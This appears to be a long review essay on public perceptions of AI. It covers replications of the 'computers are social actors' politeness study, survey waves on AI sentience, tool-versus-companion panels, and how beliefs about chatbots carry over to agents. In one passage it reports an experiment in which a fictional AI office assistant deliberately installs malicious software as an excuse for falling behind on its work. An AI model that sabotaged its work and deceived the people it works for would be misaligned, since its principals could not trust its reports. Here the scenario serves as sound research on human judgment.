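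The Alexa+ upgrade differs from the move to agents in what people had to unlearn. Alexa had disappointed many of its users, so they needed to discover that it could now do more, and Amazon had good reason to show them. On a smart display, Alexa could suggest things to ask, but when Del Rey followed a suggestion to get help choosing a lunch spot, it said it couldn't do that. Some chatbot users will need to discover that an agent fails in ways they can't see. The Consumer Reports reviewer noticed when Alexa+ entered the wrong home address and destination for an Uber, but he might not have noticed if it had passed over a cheaper ride.

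### Politeness to desktop computers

Politeness toward machines provides a test over a much longer period. You will probably rate a teacher more kindly if she asks for your opinion herself than if her colleague asks. Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people show computers the same courtesy. The finding became central to the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues.

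The experiment behind it, published in 1994, used Stanford undergraduates who worked with computers daily. A computer taught each student some facts about American culture, then gave a test and scored it, praising its own teaching as it went through the answers. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, and ten others on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 in the first group and 4.5 in the second, although the computer had used no voice or picture and had never called itself "I".

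Reeves and Nass thought the reaction came from a brain that evolved when only living things behaved socially. On that account, 30 years of experience with computers should make no difference. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) tested this by repeating the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. In the original experiment, answers also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The repeat did not find this difference either.

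Heyselaar argues that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. In the early 1990s, students mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. If this is right, the norm of treating computers socially faded as people got used to them. Heyselaar suggests that people could also stop treating today's chatbots and robots socially within a generation.

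The ratings could also mean that both groups were being polite. If people had stopped being polite, both groups should have given ratings near the original honest rating of 4.5, but both came close to the polite rating of 5.6. Heyselaar mentions that people who are used to networked devices may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. The variation in their answers was also closer to that of the original polite group. But Dutch students in 2022 and Stanford students in the 1990s may use a rating scale differently, so comparing their ratings can't show which explanation is right. The original effect may also have been overstated, since it was based on 20 people.

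Other studies give the fading account some support. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a social chatbot over three weeks and rated it as less likable, believable and intimate with each conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. Fading would produce smaller effects, but repeat studies often find them for other reasons.

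Heyselaar also argues that experiments have tended to find people treating technology socially when it was new, as with a talking car navigation system in 2005 or a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and not when it was familiar. But one of the experiments that didn't find the effect used a text chatbot in 2003, which few people can have been used to. Researchers can make almost any results fit the argument if they decide how new a technology was after seeing them.

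Even in the early years, people did not treat computers entirely like humans. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people converse by text with a partner they believed to be either a computer or a human. According to Luger and Sellen's summary, people put in more effort and said more about the relationship when they thought the partner was human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people also tried harder to please or impress an interviewer they thought was human. These results are compatible with the Stanford finding, because someone can be a little polite to a computer and much more polite to a person. But they suggest that the politeness toward computers was weak, which would make it easier to lose.

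Chatbots give far stronger social cues than the Stanford computer did. They call themselves "I", apologize and respond to thanks, so politeness toward them may fade more slowly as people get used to them. Šekrst and Karlić found that polite wording in ChatGPT prompts declined between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that some of this politeness is already fading, unless the decline came from new users.

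## How public views of AI have moved since 2021

Some surveys of opinion on AI began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or soon after it, so researchers can use them to check whether the views people held then have lasted. How to interpret a shift in answers depends partly on whether the surveys questioned the same people each time. If they didn't, the answers may have shifted because the respondents were different rather than because people changed their minds, as may also happen with polite wording in ChatGPT prompts.

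### Why two kinds of survey can disagree

The percentage of people who hold a belief about AI can stay the same even as individuals change their minds. Suppose 18 of 100 people believe that some AI systems have feelings, and over three years nine of them stop believing it while nine others start. A repeated cross-sectional survey, which samples different people each time, would show 18% both times, but a panel study, which follows the same people, would show that 18 of the 100 had changed their minds.

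The two designs can show opposite trends. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and 40 of them see it as something like a person. Over the next year, ten of those 40 decide it is only a tool, and 100 new users join, 60 of whom see it as something like a person. A panel of the original users records a fall from 40% to 30%. A new cross-sectional sample of current users records a rise to 45%, because 90 of the 200 now see it that way. Both figures are correct, but the panel measures how users' views change with experience, while the cross-section measures what the chatbot's current users think.

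In small studies, changes in who answers can greatly affect the results. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. The share who thought using AI for an academic thesis was cheating fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. Hümmer and colleagues suggest people experimented for a while, then returned to stricter standards.

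But the percentages correspond to 14 of 21, 14 of 36 and 16 of 23 respondents, and people joined and left between waves. If all 21 original respondents had stayed and kept their views, and the 15 newcomers had all found AI acceptable, the second figure would still have been 39%.

Other answers in the same study changed more steadily. On an 8-point scale, average ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9, while ratings of how safely it handles data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. Daily use rose from 52% to 96% over the same period. With so few respondents, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that as people gain experience with AI, they trust it more in some respects and less in others.

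Panels have their own weaknesses. Answering the same question six times may make people think about it more than they otherwise would. People also drop out, and those who leave may hold different views from those who stay. In a 12-month study of loneliness and chatbots by Folk and Dunn, 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Panels are also rare. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracks attitudes at Ulster University from 2024 to 2026, notes that most research on views of AI in higher education collects data only once. Tracing how those views changed therefore requires comparing unrelated studies.

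### Before and after ChatGPT

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks US adults about AI, especially sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings of its own. The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, first ran it in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers survey a new sample each time and weight it to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

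Most answers changed little when ChatGPT arrived. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the 2021 results with answers from 1,169 people in April and May 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. People felt more threatened by AI and attributed more mind to existing systems, particularly analytical thinking. They also had more moral concern for animal-like companion robots, reported seeing more stories about AI, and thought sentient AI more likely to arrive within 100 years.

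With 93 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, four or five would come out as significant by chance even if opinion hadn't moved. The researchers corrected for this with a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so most of the nine changes are probably real. The correction also makes small changes harder to detect, so the other 84 comparisons may include real changes that were too small for samples of this size to detect reliably.

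People didn't need to use a chatbot to feel more threatened by AI. Pauketat and her co-authors suggest that news coverage was partly responsible, which fits the increase in AI stories that respondents reported. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* describes a panel study that could test this more directly. It began shortly after ChatGPT's launch and links people's views of ChatGPT to the content of news reports about it. If news coverage drove the change, chatbots influenced the expectations even of people who had never used one.

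The survey next ran in November and December 2024, with 1,099 people. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. With about 1,100 people in each wave, the margin of error for the difference between two waves is about four points. The eight-point rise over three years is therefore clearly more than chance, though either four-point step on its own could be chance. These percentages leave out people with no opinion, so part of the rise could have come from opponents of a ban becoming unsure.

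By contrast, the share of Americans who believed that sentient AI already exists hardly changed, even after two years of ChatGPT. It was about 18% in 2021 and 17% in late 2024, when 45% rejected the idea and 38% weren't sure. In the Corion experiments, which Pauketat also led, describing an AI as independent made participants think it was more sentient. The public seems to link an AI's abilities to sentience less closely than those participants did, since people gave AI more credit for analytical thinking without becoming more likely to believe it was sentient.

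### Can the waves be compared?

The 2021 and 2023 surveys used the same method apart from one change in how people entered their answers. Both asked how many years it would be until AI became sentient. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought it never would and −1 if they thought it already had. The 2023 survey swapped these codes. The median estimate fell from ten years to five, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and a few people who misread the codes could have affected it. The same problem applies to a question about when the welfare of AIs would become an important social issue, but not to the remaining questions.

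Where the respondents are recruited matters much more. In 2024, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. They chose its "Representative Sample" option, which matches the population on a few characteristics. The two sets of results still differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

| Answers in late 2024 | Nationally representative sample | Prolific sample |
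|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had no experience with AI of any kind listed | 48% | 16% |
| Believed sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believed it doesn't exist | 45% | 64% |
| Weren't sure | 38% | 25% |
| Supported a ban on developing it | 66% | 57% |

The nine-point gap in support for a ban is larger than the change over three years in the representative samples. A researcher who compared the representative sample from 2021 with the Prolific sample from 2024 would have concluded that support was flat, at 58% and then 57%. Pauketat and her co-authors found that differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI didn't reliably explain such gaps, so researchers can't easily correct for the gaps.

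### More human or more of a tool?

Two other projects, both recruiting on Prolific, seem to contradict each other. One found that Americans increasingly described AI as if it were a person, while the other found that people increasingly saw their favorite AI as a tool.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 people a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. They analyzed almost 12,000 metaphors after removing answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own. The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife, and to a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 2% compared AI to a friend and 0.5% to a thief.

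To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

*A* = log [*P*("he" or "she") / *P*("it")]

A metaphor counts as human-like if *A* is above zero. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts because "he is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "it is a teacher". The researchers also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words people associate with each quality.

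The share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34% over the period. Perceived warmth rose by 41%, and perceived competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer, a search engine or a mirror.

These are relative changes, so the absolute changes may be smaller than they sound. If 20% of metaphors had been human-like at the start, a 34% rise would take the share to about 27%. Warmth is scored from −1 to 1, and a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 would be a 40% increase. The trend in human-likeness was fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.80 between the month and the monthly share. However, that correlation is based on 12 monthly figures and does not measure how much any one person's view changed.

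In the second project, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a panel of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. In each survey, respondents named their favorite AI system and said whether they saw it more as a tool or as a social actor while using it. The questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, defines a tool as "an instrument or machine you use to get things done" and a social actor as "some form of social being you can interact with".

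Luther and Sarigül, in *From Tools to Companions*, predicted that more people would choose "social actor" as AI systems became more humanlike, but fewer did so over time. Their summary does not give the size of the decline.

### Why the two results differ

Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors in August 2024, and the panel began the following month. Americans could have come to see AI as more human over one year and less human over the next. No one asked either question throughout both periods, so the data can't rule this out.

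The questions also differ enough to produce both results without any reversal in public views. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works in general, whereas the panel asked about a particular product in use. Someone who compares AI to a personal assistant adds to the human-like share, but she might well choose "tool" over "some form of social being" because she gives her assistant errands to do. The metaphors don't show people abandoning the idea of a tool either. Comparisons to tools had no significant trend, while comparisons to other non-human things, such as computers and search engines, declined.

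New users may explain part of the difference. The panel included only people who used AI or were open to using it soon, and about three quarters were users. Cheng and colleagues recruited a broader group, some of whom probably first tried a chatbot during the study. If a first conversation makes AI seem more human and later ones make it seem more ordinary, as Heyselaar's account of novelty would predict, the broader group's metaphors would become more human-like while a panel made up mostly of users moved toward "tool". Cheng and colleagues recorded which AI tools each participant had heard of or used and have published their data, so researchers could check whether the trend differs between users and nonusers.

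Dropout is the most obvious problem with the panel, which began with 1,007 people. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, puts the number in the final wave at 434, while Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, gives 514, so about half the members had left by either count. This could shift the results even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people start out seeing AI as a social actor. If 60% of them leave, compared with 45% of the others, 120 of the remaining 505 hold that view, and the share falls from 30% to 24%.

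However, changes in the panel's makeup should have pushed the result the other way. By Henestrosa's figures, people in the last wave were on average about three years older than those who had left, and the share of women rose from 49% to 53%. Cheng and colleagues found that older people and women were more likely to describe AI as human-like. If the same holds for the panel, these changes should have slightly increased the share choosing "social actor". Dropout could still explain the result if people left because of how they saw AI, perhaps because those who thought of it as a companion disliked answering questions about it. Comparing only those who answered all six surveys would remove most of this doubt.

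Members could also name a different favorite each time, from a list that included Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who switched from chatting with Alexa to using Claude for spreadsheets might change her answer from "social actor" to "tool" without revising her opinion of either.

The difference in wording alone could explain why the two studies disagree, and neither result refutes the other because the studies cover separate periods. The panel provides better evidence about how views change with use, because it surveyed the same people more than once. But its participants already used AI or were open to it, and it covers less than a year.

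### Whether the picture of AI affects anything else

The panel has found few consequences of the shift from seeing AI as a "social actor" to seeing it as a "tool". There should have been more if people's mental model of AI guided their later trust and behavior. Luther and Sarigül report that people who saw their AI as a social actor also thought it more intelligent, but this link didn't grow stronger with time. How people saw their AI's role had no effect on how close they felt to it. Regardless of how they saw it, their intention to use AI started high and then declined, apart from a slight recovery.

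In *Tool or social actor*, Klein and Utz (2026) examined credibility in four of the waves, with 618 active users at the start and 485 at the end. Within any one wave, how people saw their AI was related to how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent they thought it was. They then tested whether the same chain of effects appeared in individuals over time.

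Klein and Utz's method separates a person's usual answer from her departures from it. Suppose Ana usually rates her chatbot's credibility at 4 out of 5 and Ben usually rates his at 3. If Ana also usually sees her chatbot as more of a social actor than Ben does, the two answers will be linked in every wave. A harder test is whether Ana finds her chatbot more credible than usual after she has seen it as more of a social actor than usual. Klein and Utz found no support for this pattern.

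The link may therefore come from lasting differences between people, such as how sociable or trusting they are. If so, changing someone's picture of AI would do little to change how credible they find it. The surveys detected no such effect, but they were two months apart and could have missed one that lasted only a week.

Similarly, Utz found in *Communicative AI as Extended Mind* that people's confidence in their own thinking was unrelated to whether they saw AI as a tool or a social actor. Delegation matters more for agents, and the panel included questions about it. Ehrhardt designed tests of whether changes in how useful or creepy people find an AI predict their trust two months later, and whether changes in trust then predict what they delegate. He also planned to test whether bad experiences lower trust more than good ones raise it, as the hot stove effect suggests they might. His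 summary describes these tests but does not give their results.

### What people bring to a new chatbot

Surveys two months apart can't show how people's views form in the first weeks of use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of these, 155 completed the study.

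The more people wanted someone to talk to on day 1, before they knew which activity they would get, the more human qualities they later attributed to Replika. The correlation was 0.34 after one week, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three, so it persisted with daily use. Loneliness did not predict these attributions. Participants also attributed some mental qualities to the word games, but the wish for company made no difference there.

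People's existing beliefs about AI mattered too. Guingrich and Graziano tested which of 29 characteristics, measured on day 1, best predicted how human Replika would seem. In the more cautious of their two analyses, the useful predictors were a wish for company, belief that AI has agency or consciousness, and general attitudes to AI. Together they explained about 35% of the differences between participants.

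This is some of the best evidence that an earlier view of AI can survive regular use. But the study randomized only who used Replika, not what they believed beforehand, so a third factor could have shaped both their earlier and later beliefs. It also lasted only three weeks, and the search used only the 78 people in the chatbot group who finished. The wish for company is also a need, not an expectation learned from an earlier chatbot. If that wish keeps making chatbots seem human, the impression could last for years without any path dependence.

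*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also shows that a short study can mislead. It compared ratings of people's own AI companions with ratings of an unfamiliar chatbot over four weeks. At first the two were rated about equally human-like, with a gap of 0.13 points. The gap grew to 0.67 in the second week, then shrank to 0.35 and 0.27. Only the second week's gap was statistically significant. Sixteen of the study's 22 measures diverged that week, and those differences also shrank afterward. Two weeks of data would have suggested a much larger difference between how people see new and familiar chatbots than the full four weeks did.

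### Locked in, or barely tested?

In the AIMS results, about as many people believed in sentient AI before ChatGPT as two years after its release. Chatbots therefore can't have created that level of belief, so its stability is not good evidence for lock-in. The belief may come from films, religion or intuitions about machines. If those influences would have been the same whichever chatbot came first, *D*, the lasting difference between the two histories, is probably close to zero for this belief so far.

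Most people also had little reason to revise their views. In the representative sample from late 2024, only 29% had talked with a robot or AI. The margin of error for a change in the share who believe in sentient AI is about three points. If everyone else's views stayed the same, belief among the 29% would have had to rise or fall by about 11 points for the survey to reliably detect a change. Chatbot use could easily have had a smaller effect that didn't show up in the national figure.

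The 29% figure may be too low, since 70% of the same sample owned a smart device, and someone who asks Alexa to set a timer may not call that a conversation. But 48% reported none of the experiences on the list, which included reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with a friend or relative. Many also had no settled view to revise. The share who weren't sure whether sentient AI exists (38%) was more than twice the share who believed it does.

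The difference between the Prolific sample and the representative one doesn't predict how the public will change as it gains experience with AI. More of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI, and its members were more likely to reject the idea that sentient AI exists. But Pauketat and her co-authors found that people who read or watched more about AI tended to attribute more mind to it. If exposure explained the difference between the samples, the Prolific sample should have scored higher on mind perception. It averaged about 41 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the representative sample, so something other than exposure must separate the two groups.

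The views that changed are stronger evidence against lock-in than the stable ones are for it. Between 2021 and 2024, Americans came to feel more threatened by AI and to see it as more capable of thought, and their support for a ban on sentient AI grew. Regular users in the panel changed how they saw their favorite AI within ten months. These changes are mostly modest, and none shows that people would revise a habit such as checking only an AI's final answer. But they do show that the public's view of AI wasn't set in the first months of ChatGPT.

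A new AIMS wave would provide a better test. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. With that many users, a survey of the same size could detect a change of six or seven points among them. Surveying the same people again a year later would show whether users had changed their minds or whether people with different views had started using chatbots.

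## Whether beliefs about chatbots carry over to agents

A belief about chatbots, even one that never changes, affects how people supervise agents only if they apply it to agents too. Someone who has learned that her chatbot invents references may expect an agent to invent bookings, or she may see the agent as a different kind of thing and form her opinion of it without relying on her experience with chatbots.

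In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a user who counted her chatbot's whole record as evidence about a better agent needed 46 tasks to recognize how good the agent was, while a user who ignored that record needed six. The calculation doesn't show which user real people resemble.

### One picture of AI or several

If people have a single picture of "AI", what they learn from one system changes what they expect of every other, but if they picture each kind of system separately, years of using ChatGPT could leave their expectations of agents almost unchanged. Most people probably do some of both. Pauketat and colleagues cite research by Araujo and colleagues in which thinking about a specific field, such as justice or public health, made people trust automated decisions more, whereas thinking about AI in general made them warier.

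A simple measure of carry-over is

*c* = (change in belief about other systems) / (change in belief about the first system)

The share of a change in beliefs about chatbots that carries over to agents, *c*, would be near 1 if people had a single picture of AI and near 0 if they pictured the two separately. For beliefs to be locked in over several generations of AI, they have to carry over at every step. If *c* is 0.4 between chatbots and agents, and 0.4 again between agents and whatever replaces them, only 16% of the original change reaches the third generation. A belief would then need something else, such as a law or a workplace rule, to last.

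Beliefs can also carry over more to some tasks than to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people's belief in an AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they delegated to it, and that these beliefs spread unevenly between tasks. When a company combines many functions in one interface, such as a chat window that can also book flights and edit files, users may therefore delegate tasks the AI does badly and keep tasks it does well.

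### What chatting with one AI changes

In April 2023, many people had still never used a chatbot. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that took advantage of this. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made them fear the chatbot less, enjoy it more, and view its abilities more realistically.

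Little of this affected their views of other AI. They became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same. This suggests that people think of chatbots and other AI separately, although one short chat gives them little reason to rethink the use of AI in hiring or government.

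*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a longer experiment with a similar result. Fifty-two people recruited at a university in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order. They rated the technology as more empathetic and lifelike after the five days with ChatGPT, but their general attitudes toward AI were no different.

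However, the design could have hidden a lasting change. Twenty-seven participants talked to ChatGPT first and started the journal after only a two-day break. If ChatGPT had permanently improved their attitudes, they would have given the same answers after both weeks. Only the 25 who wrote the journal first would have shown a difference, so the experiment would have measured about half of any lasting effect.

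People may even expect different things of the same agent depending on the task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. Their trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, when OpenClaw wrote and sent an email to a professor. Trust did not fall in the same way when OpenClaw checked which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have done them more harm.

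Pochampally and colleagues think the students withdrew trust because an email can't be undone and someone else sees it. Neither is true of a chatbot's answer until the user does something with it. If they are right, people can learn little from using chatbots about how far to trust an agent with the actions that worry them most. But only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so something else about that task could have caused the drop.

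### Judging every AI by the act of one

People generalize much more readily about wrongdoing. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 people in the United States read about a chatbot or human office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law against orders. They also rated either chatbot or human assistants in general.

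In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage than after the ordinary day, and the resulting value of *c*.

| Who committed the sabotage | Group judged | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
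| A human | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Ezal, an AI | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Ezal, a human | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People thought worse of all AIs after one AI committed sabotage, but one human's sabotage hardly changed their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another but know that humans vary. In the first experiment, the change in opinion did not differ reliably between chatbot assistants and human assistants, so people also generalize about humans when the group is narrow enough.

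The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed, not to which group people thought worse of. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants rated AIs in general at 3.61, still better than the 4.05 they gave humans after an ordinary day.

Beliefs carried over less from one AI to all AIs than from one chatbot to other chatbots. That would be expected if carry-over weakens as systems become less alike, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Neither experiment asked about agents separately. Participants answered immediately after reading the story, so the effect might have disappeared within a week.

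An AI's mistakes, like its misdeeds, seem to affect how people judge other AIs. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 people, about wrong decisions in government welfare programs. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs with similar jobs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

Sabotage affected people's view of all AIs while a pleasant chat barely did, perhaps because bad behavior carries over more than good behavior does. If so, one scandal involving a chatbot could lower expectations of agents more than years of reliable answers could raise them. But the experiments also differed in method. Schmidt's participants talked to a real chatbot and then answered questions about quite different uses of AI, while the others only read a short story about Ezal. An experiment in which the assistant does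 something admirable would help to settle this.

### What people bring to a new product

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed beliefs carrying over as people used a real product. They asked 20 people to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out using Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. All the participants had used some conversational AI before, mostly ChatGPT, though two listed only Siri.

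Almost all the participants already had a strategy for writing prompts, which they had found by trial and error with other systems or picked up from friends and social media. Many of these strategies conflicted. Some people wrote long prompts because they thought more detail would produce a more detailed answer, while others wrote short ones because they thought the AI would miss things in a long one. If Copilot didn't find what participants wanted, they often blamed their own wording. They brought these habits with them to Copilot, but shared too few for the habits to count as norms.

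The participants also relied on what they believed about web search. Copilot's citations made them trust its answers more, but they didn't feel a need to open the links. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

Because everyone in the study had used conversational AI, Seymour and colleagues couldn't compare them with newcomers. Copilot also only answered questions, so moving to it from ChatGPT was a much smaller step than moving to an agent. Still, the study suggests that people apply their beliefs about an old product to a new one that resembles it, whether or not they think of the old one as AI. Resemblance to things other than computers can matter too. In a study by Chernyak and Gary that Manoli's team cites, children with a pet dog treated robot dogs better than other children did. People will therefore probably carry over more expectations from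 chatbots to an agent that appears in ChatGPT's window than to one that runs in a programmer's terminal.

People don't necessarily separate products the way companies do. OpenAI markets ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, while Replika's maker sells it as a companion. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used one of the two for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Interviewees could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities.

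Someone who confides in ChatGPT will probably already have some trust in it if she later asks it to manage her bank account. That trust may come from how kindly it responded when she told it about a family quarrel, which is no evidence that it can handle money. But the survey covered unusually heavy users, so this may be a problem for only a minority.

### When an AI that seems to feel begins to act

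Agents may also change what people think an AI is. Pauketat and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, all about the fictional assistant Corion. In the first two, described earlier, reading that Corion was autonomous made it seem more sentient, and reading that it was sentient made it seem more autonomous. In the other two, with 741 and 1,451 people, participants read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

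Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general, so these experiments also test whether a description of one AI changes people's views of other AIs. The table shows results from the largest experiment in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| What people judged | Effect of reading that Corion is sentient | Effect of reading that Corion is autonomous |
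|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind Corion has | 1.97 | 0.71 |
| Whether AIs deserve good treatment | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Whether AI is a threat | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.11 |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases both mind perception and moral consideration more than autonomy does. The evidence is strong for mind perception but weaker for moral consideration. In the largest experiment, describing AIs as sentient and describing them as autonomous had similar effects on how people thought AIs should be treated. In the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on these views, at 0.44 standard deviations compared with 0.24 for sentience.

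Autonomy made AI seem slightly more threatening in all three experiments that tested it. Sentience made AI seem more threatening in only one of three. Autonomy never increased support for banning advanced AI, even though people who felt more threatened were generally more likely to support a ban. The increase in perceived threat was apparently too small to change people's policy preferences.

Someone who has come to think of AI as having feelings from using chatbots would probably see more of a mind in an agent that acts on its own than in a chatbot. She might also be a little more afraid of AI, but she probably wouldn't think it deserved better treatment. The closest comparison is between people who read that Corion was only sentient and people who read that it was both sentient and autonomous. The second group thought Corion had more of a mind, but was not reliably more likely to think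 AIs deserved good treatment. They also found AI more threatening in the experiment with 741 people, but that difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference in the larger experiment.

If the agent worked silently and had none of a chatbot's warmth, she might also stop thinking of it as something that feels. She would then probably see much less of a mind in it than in her old chatbot, despite its greater independence.

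But chatbots may not have led most people to think AI has feelings. In the national surveys, the share of Americans who believed that sentient AI exists barely changed after ChatGPT's release, while people came to see AI as more capable of analytical thinking. If people learned from chatbots that AI can think, an agent that makes plans will surprise them less.

What people learn also depends on how companies present their products. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, the published version of the video experiments described earlier, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the companion video led people to attribute more cognitive and emotional capacities to language models. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but they did affect people's trust in language models and their general feelings about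 them.

Participants were rating language models in general, so a company that advertises one chatbot as a companion could affect how people see other models, including those inside agents. The advertising could also teach customers to attribute intentions and feelings to models together, as participants in the Corion experiments tended to do anyway.

### Mind perception and blame

People may blame an agent for harm that its user or maker should answer for. Psychologists generally think that people hold something responsible when it seems to have agency, and feel moral concern for it when it seems able to feel. If they are right, people who thought a chatbot could be hurt might think an agent can do wrong.

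The evidence on blame is mixed. In a study by Hong that Manoli and colleagues review, 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially if the victim died. But in a study by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about a human, an AI or a corporation whose decision put others at risk, and they blamed the AI least when harm followed. Stuart and Kneer argue that after a bad outcome, people look for a human they can hold responsible.

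Other studies found that people blame service robots less than the companies that use them, partly because they think robots have little control over what happens. Perceived control might also explain the difference between the car and the other AI, since a self-driving car obviously controls its own steering. If so, people would blame an agent that works alone for hours more than a chatbot that gives the same bad advice, because the chatbot's user chose to act on it.

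The sabotage experiments give this idea little support. In both, participants rated the human saboteur as more likely to do wrong than the AI saboteur (5.30 to 4.53 and 5.58 to 5.17). Manoli's team writes that people judged the chatbot more harshly in the first experiment, but the averages in their paper show the opposite. These ratings only measure what people expect an assistant to do. Someone can expect a machine to do wrong and still blame its owner when it does.

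Chatbot users may also habitually blame themselves, as many of the Copilot users did. With a chatbot, better wording often fixes the problem. A user who takes this habit to an agent might rewrite her instructions several times before she suspects that the agent is at fault.

### Newcomers with Operator and Manus

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* comes closest to showing what happens when chatbot users first try agents. Its 31 participants were mostly frequent users of chatbots and similar tools, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long session, each attempted two tasks with one of two agents, OpenAI's Operator or Manus. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and participants generally completed them and were impressed by the agents.

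Several problems came from mistaken mental models. Besides the people who typed only the first step of a task, some misunderstood the "Take Over" button, which lets the user control the agent's browser. When Operator asked them to use it to sign in to Google Slides, they thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." Another had expected Operator to make slides without using an outside website.

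Fourteen participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people didn't realize that it had failed. They suspected the website, their own security settings or their own ignorance.

Some mistaken beliefs were too pessimistic, and an hour of use was enough to correct them, at least for one task. One participant had expected to provide source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research. Another came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant".

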